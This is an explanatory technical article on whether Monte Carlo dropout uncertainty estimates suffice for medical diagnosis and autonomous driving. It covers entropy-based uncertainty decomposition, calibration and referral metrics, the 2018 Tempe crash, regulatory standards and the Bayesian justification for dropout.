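# Are dropout-based uncertainty estimates good enough for medical diagnosis and autonomous driving?

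## What does it mean for a network to know what it does not know, and how does dropout measure it?

Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a prediction. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match labelled examples. MC dropout runs the trained network several times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and uses the variation between the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) set out the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which they first circulated in 2015. Researchers have since proposed using it to read medical scans and to process images from self-driving cars' cameras, where a confident mistake can injure someone.

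The final step of an ordinary classifier, the softmax, converts the raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these, the softmax confidence, is not a safe estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. The softmax divides all of the probability among the classes in the training data, leaving no share for "none of these", and ordinary training does not determine how the network should treat inputs unlike that data. Gal and Ghahramani sketch a two-class case in which a point far outside the training data is assigned to class 1 with probability 1, because the fitted curve happens to extrapolate to a high score there. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) deliberately generated images that no human could recognise, some of them resembling television static, which good image classifiers labelled as familiar objects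 with 99.99% confidence.

There is a mathematical reason why many image networks make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive signal on unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear function inside each. If almost any input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that it never leaves with further scaling. The gap between the top score and the others then keeps growing, and the softmax, which exponentiates the scores, pushes the confidence towards 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and they point out that rescaling the softmax afterwards does not fix it.

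Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly cover real images, but measurements on real images are consistent with it. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of those ten kinds and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them.

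Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe the ideal as a model that "knows what it does not know". In measurable terms, the model's predicted probabilities should spread out over the classes as inputs become less like the training data. In practice, this means giving every prediction a second number that is high when the prediction should not be trusted.

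### Two sources of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More training data of the relevant kind would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

Screening retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness, can involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is aleatoric if a photograph is too blurred to show whether a small bleed is present, and epistemic if the photograph comes from a type of camera absent from the training set. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built a large test of uncertainty methods on such photographs in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They list different measuring devices, visual artefacts and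 signs of disease missing from the training data as reasons a good model should flag a case for an expert.

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) give driving examples of both kinds of uncertainty. Their network assigned a class to every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, where a pixel could plausibly belong to the object or its surroundings. Epistemic uncertainty was high on a stretch of footpath that the network failed to recognize.

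Kendall and Gal also checked whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behave as their definitions require. The network's epistemic score (the variance of its raw scores between passes, in thousandths) was 1.96 after training on a quarter of the street scenes and 1.36 after training on all of them. The fully trained network's score rose to 11.8 on pictures of indoor rooms. Both changes fit the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal also conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but their results on this are mixed. For depth estimation, the aleatoric score stayed about level, at 0.485 on familiar scenes and 0.461 on unfamiliar ones. For pixel labelling, it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

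The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly a matter of choice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and its inputs. One example is a May 2016 crash that Kendall and Gal use as motivation, in which an assisted-driving car's perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky and the driver died. For a model that receives only camera images, white paint against a bright sky might count as irreducible noise. With radar input, or more side-on trailers in the training set, the ambiguity shrinks and the same mistake looks like missing knowledge.

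### From dropout to MC dropout

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) randomly switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they presented a training example. Because the active units kept changing, each unit had to learn features that were useful alongside many different combinations of others. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

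To make predictions, Hinton and colleagues switched all the units back on and halved the weights leaving each hidden unit, to compensate for having twice as many units active. They regarded this single "mean network" as a fast approximation to averaging a huge number of thinned networks that share their weights (a layer of N units has 2 to the power N possible thinnings). It works well as an average, but its output doesn't show whether the thinned networks agreed with one another.

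MC dropout recovers that information by leaving dropout on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. At prediction time, keep dropout on. Draw a random set of units to switch off and run the network on the input. This is one forward pass.
3. Repeat with fresh draws until there are T passes on the same input.
4. Average the T outputs to obtain the prediction.
5. Measure the spread of the T outputs to obtain the uncertainty.

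"Monte Carlo" means estimating a quantity by random sampling. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots and reported that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes.

For example, Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer, then rotated an image of the digit 1 through twelve positions and ran 100 passes on each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the upright digit, the scores for the classes stayed well apart in every pass. On the two images classified as 5, the scores overlapped, so the answer depended on which units were off. The softmax output for a class on those images could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 from one pass to the next.

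In another experiment, several networks had to continue a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond the end of the data. Far from the data, a network with ordinary dropout gave a senseless value and no sign of uncertainty. With MC dropout the network was just as wrong, but the spread of its predictions widened with distance from the data, which is the desired warning. The spread kept widening only with ReLU units; it stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off for large signals. Both networks had the same data, so the difference came from their design, and the spread is therefore not a pure measure of missing knowledge.

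Gal and Ghahramani justified the method by arguing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which computes a posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. The algorithm runs the same way whether or not that argument holds. Convenience probably contributed at least as much to the method's popularity. The Bayesian alternatives that Gal and Ghahramani describe doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. MC dropout needs no new architecture, and anyone with a network already trained with dropout can apply it without retraining. If the network was trained without dropout, they have to add dropout layers and retrain it. MC dropout also takes T forward passes instead of one, although a computer with spare capacity can run them in parallel.

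### The formulas, and a case with two classes

Suppose first that the output is a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. Write yₜ for the output of pass t. The predictive mean m and the predictive variance v are

m = (1/T) Σₜ yₜ

v = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ yₜ² − m²

The last two terms of v together are the variance of the T outputs, which serves as the epistemic part. The term 1/τ is the assumed measurement noise, which is the aleatoric part. Gal and Ghahramani compute τ from the training settings as τ = p l² / (2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, l is a length-scale chosen in advance, and p is the probability of keeping a unit, which is one minus the dropout rate.

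1/τ computed this way is the same for every input, so it cannot identify a bad one. Kendall and Gal therefore let the network predict a separate noise level σ² for each input, and they replace 1/τ with the average of that input's predictions over the dropout passes. The network learns σ² without noise labels because the training objective divides the squared error by σ² and adds a penalty that grows with log σ². Predicting high noise lowers the loss where errors are persistently large and raises it elsewhere.

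For classification, write pₜ(c) for the probability that pass t gives to class c, and m(c) for the average of these over the T passes. The entropy of a set of probabilities q, in bits, is

H(q) = − Σ q(c) log₂ q(c), summed over the classes c

With two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when the split is even. Three quantities follow:

- Predictive entropy, the total uncertainty: H(m)
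- Average entropy, the aleatoric part: (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)
- Mutual information, the epistemic part: H(m) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain the last measure as how much we would learn about the weights from the input's true label. If all plausible weights already give the same answer, we would learn nothing from the label. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces the measure to 2011 work on choosing which examples to label next, where this is the quantity of interest.

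Now let a network sort scans into diseased and healthy, and consider three scans. All entropies are in bits.

| Probability of disease in the passes | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 in every pass | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 in half of them, 0.1 in the other half | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 in every pass | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

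For the first scan, every thinned network predicts a probability of 0.5, as one would expect for a truly ambiguous image. For the second, each network strongly favors one answer, but the networks disagree about which. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so only the mutual information distinguishes them.

The third scan is the dangerous one. Suppose it shows a condition absent from the training data and the patient is healthy. Every pass assigns 99% probability to the same wrong answer, so both measures are close to zero, as they would be for an easy, familiar scan with the same outputs. No formula applied to these outputs can flag this scan without also flagging the easy one. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so a confident average prediction always forces both down.

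The theorem about ReLU networks should also hold for each dropout pass, because a ReLU network with some of its units switched off is still a ReLU network. Far enough from the data, each pass would then give nearly all the probability to a single class, so the average entropy of the passes would approach zero. Dropout could warn of uncertainty there only if the passes favored different classes, which the theorem does not guarantee.

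Some studies report the variance of the softmax probabilities across passes instead of the mutual information. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, so the choice matters less than it may seem. For the second scan, the variances of the two class probabilities add up to 0.32, and the mutual information is 0.37 in natural-logarithm units (equivalent to the earlier 0.53 bits).

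### How far the split holds

The textbook advice is to take a better picture when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and to gather more training data or ask an expert when epistemic uncertainty is high. This works only if the two vary independently, and there is a fair amount of evidence that they often don't.

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, studied which combinations of the two parts a finite number of passes can produce at all. They found that the parts constrain each other when the average entropy is below 1/T bits. Take ten passes whose average is 0.99. The most disagreement that fits is nine passes at 1 and one at 0.9, which gives an average entropy of 0.047 bits and a mutual information of 0.034. So with ten passes at this average the epistemic part can never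 be the larger one, whatever the image shows. With a hundred passes it could be, if a single pass gave 0 and the other ninety-nine gave 1. (For more than two classes, the exact shape of the limit rests on a conjecture that their simulations support.)

Christensen and colleagues then trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million weights, and measured uncertainty with MC dropout and with deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The formulas above also apply to ensembles, with one network in place of each pass. Larger classifiers were more accurate and more confident, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to around 20% in the largest. The aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at identifying images of classes withheld from training, even though epistemic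 uncertainty is supposed to detect such unfamiliar images.

Other papers also report that the two parts are hard to separate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* cites a large 2024 benchmark in which they had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, cites results in which aleatoric and epistemic scores did about equally well at detecting foreign inputs and at predicting disagreement between human annotators. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the entropy split nor one common alternative separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

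Mutual information is also odd in that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes. If the passes give predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a reasonable picture of knowing nothing, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with a full bit if half of them give exactly 0 and half exactly 1. The paper instead splits uncertainty using variances computed for each class.

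It seems safest to read mutual information simply as a measure of disagreement between passes. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty may be unnecessary for deciding which cases a human should see. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty because either kind can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Calibration, failure detection and unfamiliar inputs

"Good uncertainty estimates" can mean at least three things, and a method may deliver one without the others. All three are harder to achieve under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two forms of shift. In the first, the inputs look different but the right answer is still among the known classes, as with a blurred photograph or a new scanner. In the second, usually called out-of-distribution input, the input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as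 an unknown disease or an object that has no class.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The common metric is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group s, and averages the gaps in proportion to the group sizes nₛ:

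ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) × |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

**Failure detection** means using the uncertainty score to separate the model's wrong predictions from its right ones. Only the ranking of the scores matters. The usual metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of wrong predictions caught against the share of right predictions falsely flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

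A clinic would use such a score for selective prediction, in which the model decides only the cases with the lowest uncertainty and refers the rest to a human or a fallback. The share it refers is the referral rate. Band and colleagues rank the test images by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain fraction, measure accuracy on the rest, and repeat this for every possible fraction. Suppose a model misreads 100 scans out of 1,000 and refers 200. If the score is unrelated to the errors, the referred scans will include about 20 of them, and accuracy on the other 800 will stay at about 90%. If the referred scans include 50 of the errors, accuracy on the rest rises to about 94%. With a perfect score, they would include all 100, and accuracy on the rest would be 100%.

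**Out-of-distribution detection** tests whether the score separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, whatever the model predicts for them. AUROC can measure this too, with foreign and familiar inputs in place of wrong and right predictions, but it can make a score look better than it is. In the house-number experiment by Hein and colleagues, plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

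A score can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. In the main test set of Band and colleagues, 19.2% of the eyes have sight-threatening disease. A model that ignores the image and gives every eye a 19.2% probability of disease is perfectly calibrated, a loophole in ECE that Ovadia and colleagues point out. But its AUROC for failure detection is 0.5, and its accuracy stays at about 81% however many patients it refers. Conversely, a model that is right 80% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong, has an AUROC of 1. Its ECE is about 0.20, though, and every prediction it makes with 95% confidence is wrong.

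Failure detection and out-of-distribution detection can conflict. In one task, Band and colleagues train a model on eyes with at most moderate disease and test it on severe cases. They expect a good model to classify most of these correctly, because severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, but still to show raised uncertainty. When the model classifies a severe case correctly, raised uncertainty counts as a success for out-of-distribution detection but a false alarm for failure detection, and in a clinic it uses up a specialist's time on a diagnosis that was already right.

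## What do medical diagnosis and driving require of an uncertainty estimate?

Whether an uncertainty score is adequate depends on its calibration, how well it detects failures and out-of-distribution inputs, and what happens after a warning. A hospital has to find someone to read the scans that the model refers, and a car has to respond within seconds. A score that works well in one clinic could therefore lead to more referrals than another clinic's staff can handle, and a warning that would help a radiologist could come too late for a car to brake.

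The table breaks "adequate" into nine requirements, each with a measurement that could show whether a method meets it.

| Use | Requirement | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | Few confident false negatives | Share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy and does not refer |
| Diagnosis | A referral rate that staff can absorb | Share of patients above a threshold fixed in advance |
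| Diagnosis | Validity at new hospitals and on new scanners | The same two figures there, with the threshold unchanged |
| Diagnosis | Reliability for each patient and subgroup | The same two figures per patient, for each group separately |
| Driving | A warning in time to act | Time left when the warning arrives, against the time the car needs |
| Driving | Few false alarms | False alarms per hour of driving |
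| Driving | Uncertainty about whole objects as well as pixels | Share of missed or misclassified objects that the score flags |
| Driving | Sensitivity to unknown objects | Share of such objects flagged at the tolerable false-alarm rate |
| Driving | Uncertainty that reaches the planning software | Change in collisions and needless braking when the planner uses it |

No single standard for uncertainty estimates fits every case. A clinic can accept more missed diagnoses for some diseases than for others, and more false alarms are acceptable in a car that responds by slowing gently than in one that brakes hard.

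### Missed disease and the cost of referral

The most dangerous error in diagnosis is usually a confident false negative, where the model classifies an ill patient as healthy with low uncertainty and nobody reviews the case. A false positive causes worry and expense, but it normally leads to a further examination, which has a good chance of revealing the mistake.

Suppose a model reads the scans of 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are ill, and misses 200 of them. The clinic refers the 30% of patients with the highest uncertainty estimates to specialists, who we assume make no errors. If the referred patients include 60% of the misses, the specialists find 120 of them and 80 remain. If the clinic had instead referred 3,000 patients at random, the specialists would have found about 60 of the misses and about 140 would remain.

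The clinic's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it finds, is 90% with the model alone, 93% with random referral and 96% with referral by uncertainty. Half of the improvement therefore comes from having specialists read more scans. Reporting only the fall from 200 misses to 80 would overstate the benefit of the uncertainty score by a factor of two. Softmax confidence is a harder baseline to beat than random referral, and it requires no extra computation.

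Figures that pool all errors can hide a failure on the misses. Suppose the same model also calls 800 of the 8,000 healthy patients ill. If the 3,000 referrals include 680 of these false positives and 60 of the 200 misses, they catch 74% of all errors but only 30% of the misses, which is no better than chance. A screening programme that sets a minimum sensitivity, as the UK's does for retinal images, needs a separate figure for misses.

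Referrals also take time. At two minutes a scan, 3,000 of them would take a specialist 100 hours, and the clinic would be reading 25 scans for every miss it found. That could be worthwhile for a fast-moving cancer but may not be for a condition that the next annual check would catch anyway.

The referral rate is also harder to control than most experiments suggest. A researcher can rank a finished test set and remove exactly 30% of it, but a clinic sees patients one at a time. It has to fix a threshold in advance, and the number of referrals then depends on which patients come in. If a new scanner produces grainier images and every uncertainty score rises, a threshold that used to refer 30% of patients might refer 60%. Caution is reasonable when images are unfamiliar, but for every 10,000 patients the clinic would now have 6,000 scans to read instead of 3,000. It would be worse if the new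 scanner caused more errors without raising the scores, because the referral rate would look normal and staff would have no reason to suspect a problem. A test at a new hospital should therefore keep the old threshold. Choosing a new one requires correct diagnoses from that hospital, which it may not have when it starts using the model.

The referral rate per image can also be lower than the rate per patient. Referring 30% of eyes could mean referring anywhere from 30% of patients, if both eyes are always referred together, to 60%, if they never are. The difference is larger for a scan made up of many slices, where one uncertain slice could be enough to send the patient to a specialist.

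Averages over patients can also mislead. In the worked example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients attend a hospital with a new scanner, and 200 of them are ill. The model misses 50 of these and 150 of the 1,800 ill patients elsewhere. The uncertainty score flags only 10 of the 50 misses at the hospital with the new scanner, but 110 of the 150 elsewhere. Overall it still flags 120 of the 200 misses, as before. But after referral, 20% of the ill patients at the hospital with the new scanner remain undetected, compared with about 2% at the other hospitals. The same could happen to an age group, an ethnic group or people with a rare form of the disease, and the pooled figures would not show it.

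### Seconds, frames and false alarms

A car cannot pass a difficult image to a specialist. It can slow down, stop, or hand control to a human driver if there is one, and each of these takes time.

McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give a rough idea of the time available. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, typically has a range of about 100 metres, and a car at a legal speed of about 30 metres per second covers that in 3.3 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes 64 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is firm but within an ordinary car's ability on a dry road. That leaves 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect a stationary obstacle, classify it, judge the uncertainty and apply the brakes. A camera running at ten frames a second captures twelve frames in that time. Methods that run the network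 repeatedly add delay on the computers built into cars, as Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*.

A driving system must also raise few false alarms. At ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour, or about one every 17 minutes. If the car brakes hard each time, passengers will not put up with it, and someone may drive into the back of the car. Keeping false alarms to one in 100 hours requires a rate of one in 3.6 million frames. If the software scores 20 objects in each frame separately, one false alarm per 10,000 scores means 72 an hour.

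Researchers usually test at far higher rates than these. The house-number experiment in the previous section used a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. A car that rejected 5% of familiar images would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Acting only when several frames in a row give a warning would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the errors were independent. Three independent errors in a row, at one in 10,000 each, would almost never happen. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes an error in one frame will often cause another in the next. Waiting for the second and third frames also uses 0.2 of the 1.2 seconds.

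### Whole objects, and objects with no name

Many driving networks assign a class to every pixel, so they can be scored by the share of pixels they label correctly. McAllister and colleagues argue against judging them this way because they consider missed objects and false detections more important than exact boundaries, and large errors in distance more important than millimetre precision. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 0.05% of a two-megapixel image, so a network could miss her completely and still label 99.95% of the pixels correctly.

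An uncertainty score could likewise do well at finding wrong pixels just by highlighting the edges of objects, where small errors seldom matter, yet fail to flag a pedestrian whom the network had labelled as road.

A detector that draws boxes around objects usually attaches an uncertainty score to each box, so an object it misses gets no score. A pixel map still assigns a score to the place where the missed object stands, which is one reason to want both per-box and per-pixel scores.

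Some objects on the road will belong to none of the network's classes. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving, warns that a car may behave unsafely or unpredictably if it does not identify such an object as unknown. The review associates aleatoric uncertainty with sensor noise, distance, rain, fog, snow and one object hiding another, and suggests that the car respond by slowing to a safer speed or stopping in a safe area. Slowing down would also be a sensible response to an unknown object, but the network may classify a fallen load as ordinary road. Fog is easier to detect because it affects much of the image and the car can measure it in other ways.

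### From perception to the brakes

An uncertainty estimate helps only if the rest of the software can use it. McAllister and colleagues describe the usual design of self-driving software as a chain of three parts. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and the decision layer chooses how to steer and brake. They want each part to pass on its uncertainty and to accept the uncertainty of the part before it.

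Their example is a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of the automated one. Perception detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on only its best guess, prediction forecasts that the car will go straight on, and the decision layer gets no input that would justify slowing down. If perception instead passes on a 30% chance that the car is in the turning lane, its estimate still favours the wrong lane, but prediction can include a path that crosses in front. Braking gently may then be worthwhile because a collision would be so severe.

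This case was hypothetical, and McAllister and colleagues did not build the system. They knew of no work on feeding perception uncertainty into prediction. One option was to pass a set of samples to the prediction stage, which MC dropout can produce, but they thought this was of limited use in real time and called finding an efficient alternative an open problem. They also warned against making collision risk the only measure of success, since a car that never moves would then score best. They would judge each part by its effect on crashes, comfort and journey efficiency.

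Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked for a self-driving company in Munich and for Volkswagen, use ideas from safety engineering and reach a different conclusion. They treat an uncertainty estimate as a fault detector that runs while the car is driving, like the circuits that check for failing hardware. A fault is either present or absent, so they judge the estimate by whether it crosses a threshold when a fault is present. They propose listing the faults that matter, choosing thresholds and measuring the share of faults caught, which engineers call diagnostic coverage. In the medical example, the estimate caught 60% of missed disease cases.

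The list of faults has to be specific. "Car mistaken for a pedestrian" and "pedestrian mistaken for a car" should be listed separately because their consequences differ, and an orientation error of 5 degrees may be tolerable where one of 10 is not. Aravantinos and Schlicht prefer this test partly because there is no ground truth for the uncertainty of an image. If two networks both recognise a pedestrian but report different uncertainties, we can't directly tell which is right. Running one of them repeatedly with dropout doesn't answer this, because all the samples come from the network being tested.

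The right approach seems to depend on the system's design. If the uncertainty score only triggers a fallback, only its ranking of cases and the choice of threshold matter. If a planner weighs a 30% chance that a car will turn against the disadvantages of braking, the 30% has to be roughly accurate, so calibration matters too. McAllister and colleagues would pass probabilities through every stage of the system and make a hard decision only at the end, which is a more ambitious requirement and harder to test.

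### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a record of what the car's software did, which shows what can happen when a classification keeps changing and the rest of the system handles the changes badly. Dropout was not at issue in this crash.

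The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor or software failure.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
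| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. So it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or travelling along the next lane, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

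The driving system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Stopping from 43 mph at the maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 27 metres, even if the brakes had reached full force at once. The car still had enough room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was nearly 50 metres away.

The car did not brake 1.2 seconds before impact either, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. During the delay, the system checked the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay out of concern that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and its audible alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down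 until about a second before the crash. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor oversight of its operators, had contributed to the circumstances of the crash.

A probability for each class would not have been enough on its own to save the woman, even though the flickering labels were a sign of uncertainty for more than two seconds while there was still room to stop. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow the lane and that unknown objects would stay put, so no mixture of the three would have produced a path across the road. The planner would have needed either the woman's past positions or a rule to slow down for anything ahead that it could not classify consistently.

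Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible. Neither change depends on a better uncertainty score.

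### What rules and standards require

The main rules and standards in both fields set goals for accuracy, testing and oversight, and leave it to the manufacturer to show that its product meets them. None appears to prescribe a method for estimating a network's uncertainty or a numerical threshold for it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends what manufacturers should submit about these devices and how to manage them from design to maintenance. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, summarise the expectations as testing across representative populations, dealing with bias early and monitoring performance after release. These are fairly close to the requirements on subgroups and new hospitals.

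The FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft. It put the final version on the "B-list" of an agenda, and according to MedTech Dive, the agency would finish documents on that list only if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that guidance on AI was a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations.

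The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA generally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. This approach is poorly suited to distribution shift, because scanners and patients can change even when the software doesn't. Congress has told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use. Manufacturers can already describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new submission, following the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan might cover resetting a referral threshold for a new scanner.

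The FDA has come closest to addressing uncertainty estimates in an August 2026 discussion paper on a different sort of product, namely devices that use generative AI (such as medical chatbots). The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists whether a device "explains uncertainty" among the things testing might examine. The FDA's paper imposes no requirements, and explaining uncertainty to a user in words is a different task from ranking scans by how uncertain a model is about them.

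The European Union's binding AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. A referral score could help with all of this, but the Act does not require one. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties directly to medical devices whose AI needs an outside assessment. It applies to road vehicles indirectly, because the EU must take the requirements into account when it writes vehicle-approval rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

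For vehicles, much of the detail is in industry standards. The established standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics and software. As Aravantinos and Schlicht describe it, engineers begin with hazards to the whole car, grade the safety goals from A to D by the rigour they require, and only then derive requirements for a component such as a neural network. On this view, safety is a property of the whole car rather than of the network.

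ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, which reasonably describes the Tempe car's situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which was due for a final vote in June 2026, takes a similar approach and adds audits of how the manufacturer manages safety. Under either UL 4600 or the UN regulation, a manufacturer that relied on MC dropout would have to choose its own thresholds and defend them with evidence about the whole vehicle.

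## Is dropout sampling a sound approximation to Bayesian inference?

A manufacturer could defend its use of MC dropout by citing Gal and Ghahramani's argument that the method approximates Bayesian inference. If the approximation is close, the spread between forward passes reflects how much uncertainty the training data leave, and a warning of high uncertainty deserves some trust even on inputs that nobody thought to test. Later papers criticized the approximation on several grounds. Most of the criticisms are at least partly right, but some matter more than others for medical diagnosis or autonomous driving.

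### Inference over weights

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of a network's weights. Bayesian inference keeps every setting and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, commonly a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the likelihood, meaning the probability that a network with those weights gives to the observed labels. Rescaling the results so that they sum to one gives the posterior. With ω for all the weights together, X for the training inputs and Y for their labels,

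p(ω | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, ω) p(ω)

To make a prediction y* for a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

Suppose only two settings are possible, A and B, and they are equally probable at first. A gives each correct training label a probability of 0.8, and B gives it 0.6. After one example, the probability of A is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. After ten examples, it is 95%. If A and B disagree about a new scan, their disagreement should therefore contribute less to epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate. If the training data favoured neither setting, both would stay at 50% and their disagreement should keep its full weight.

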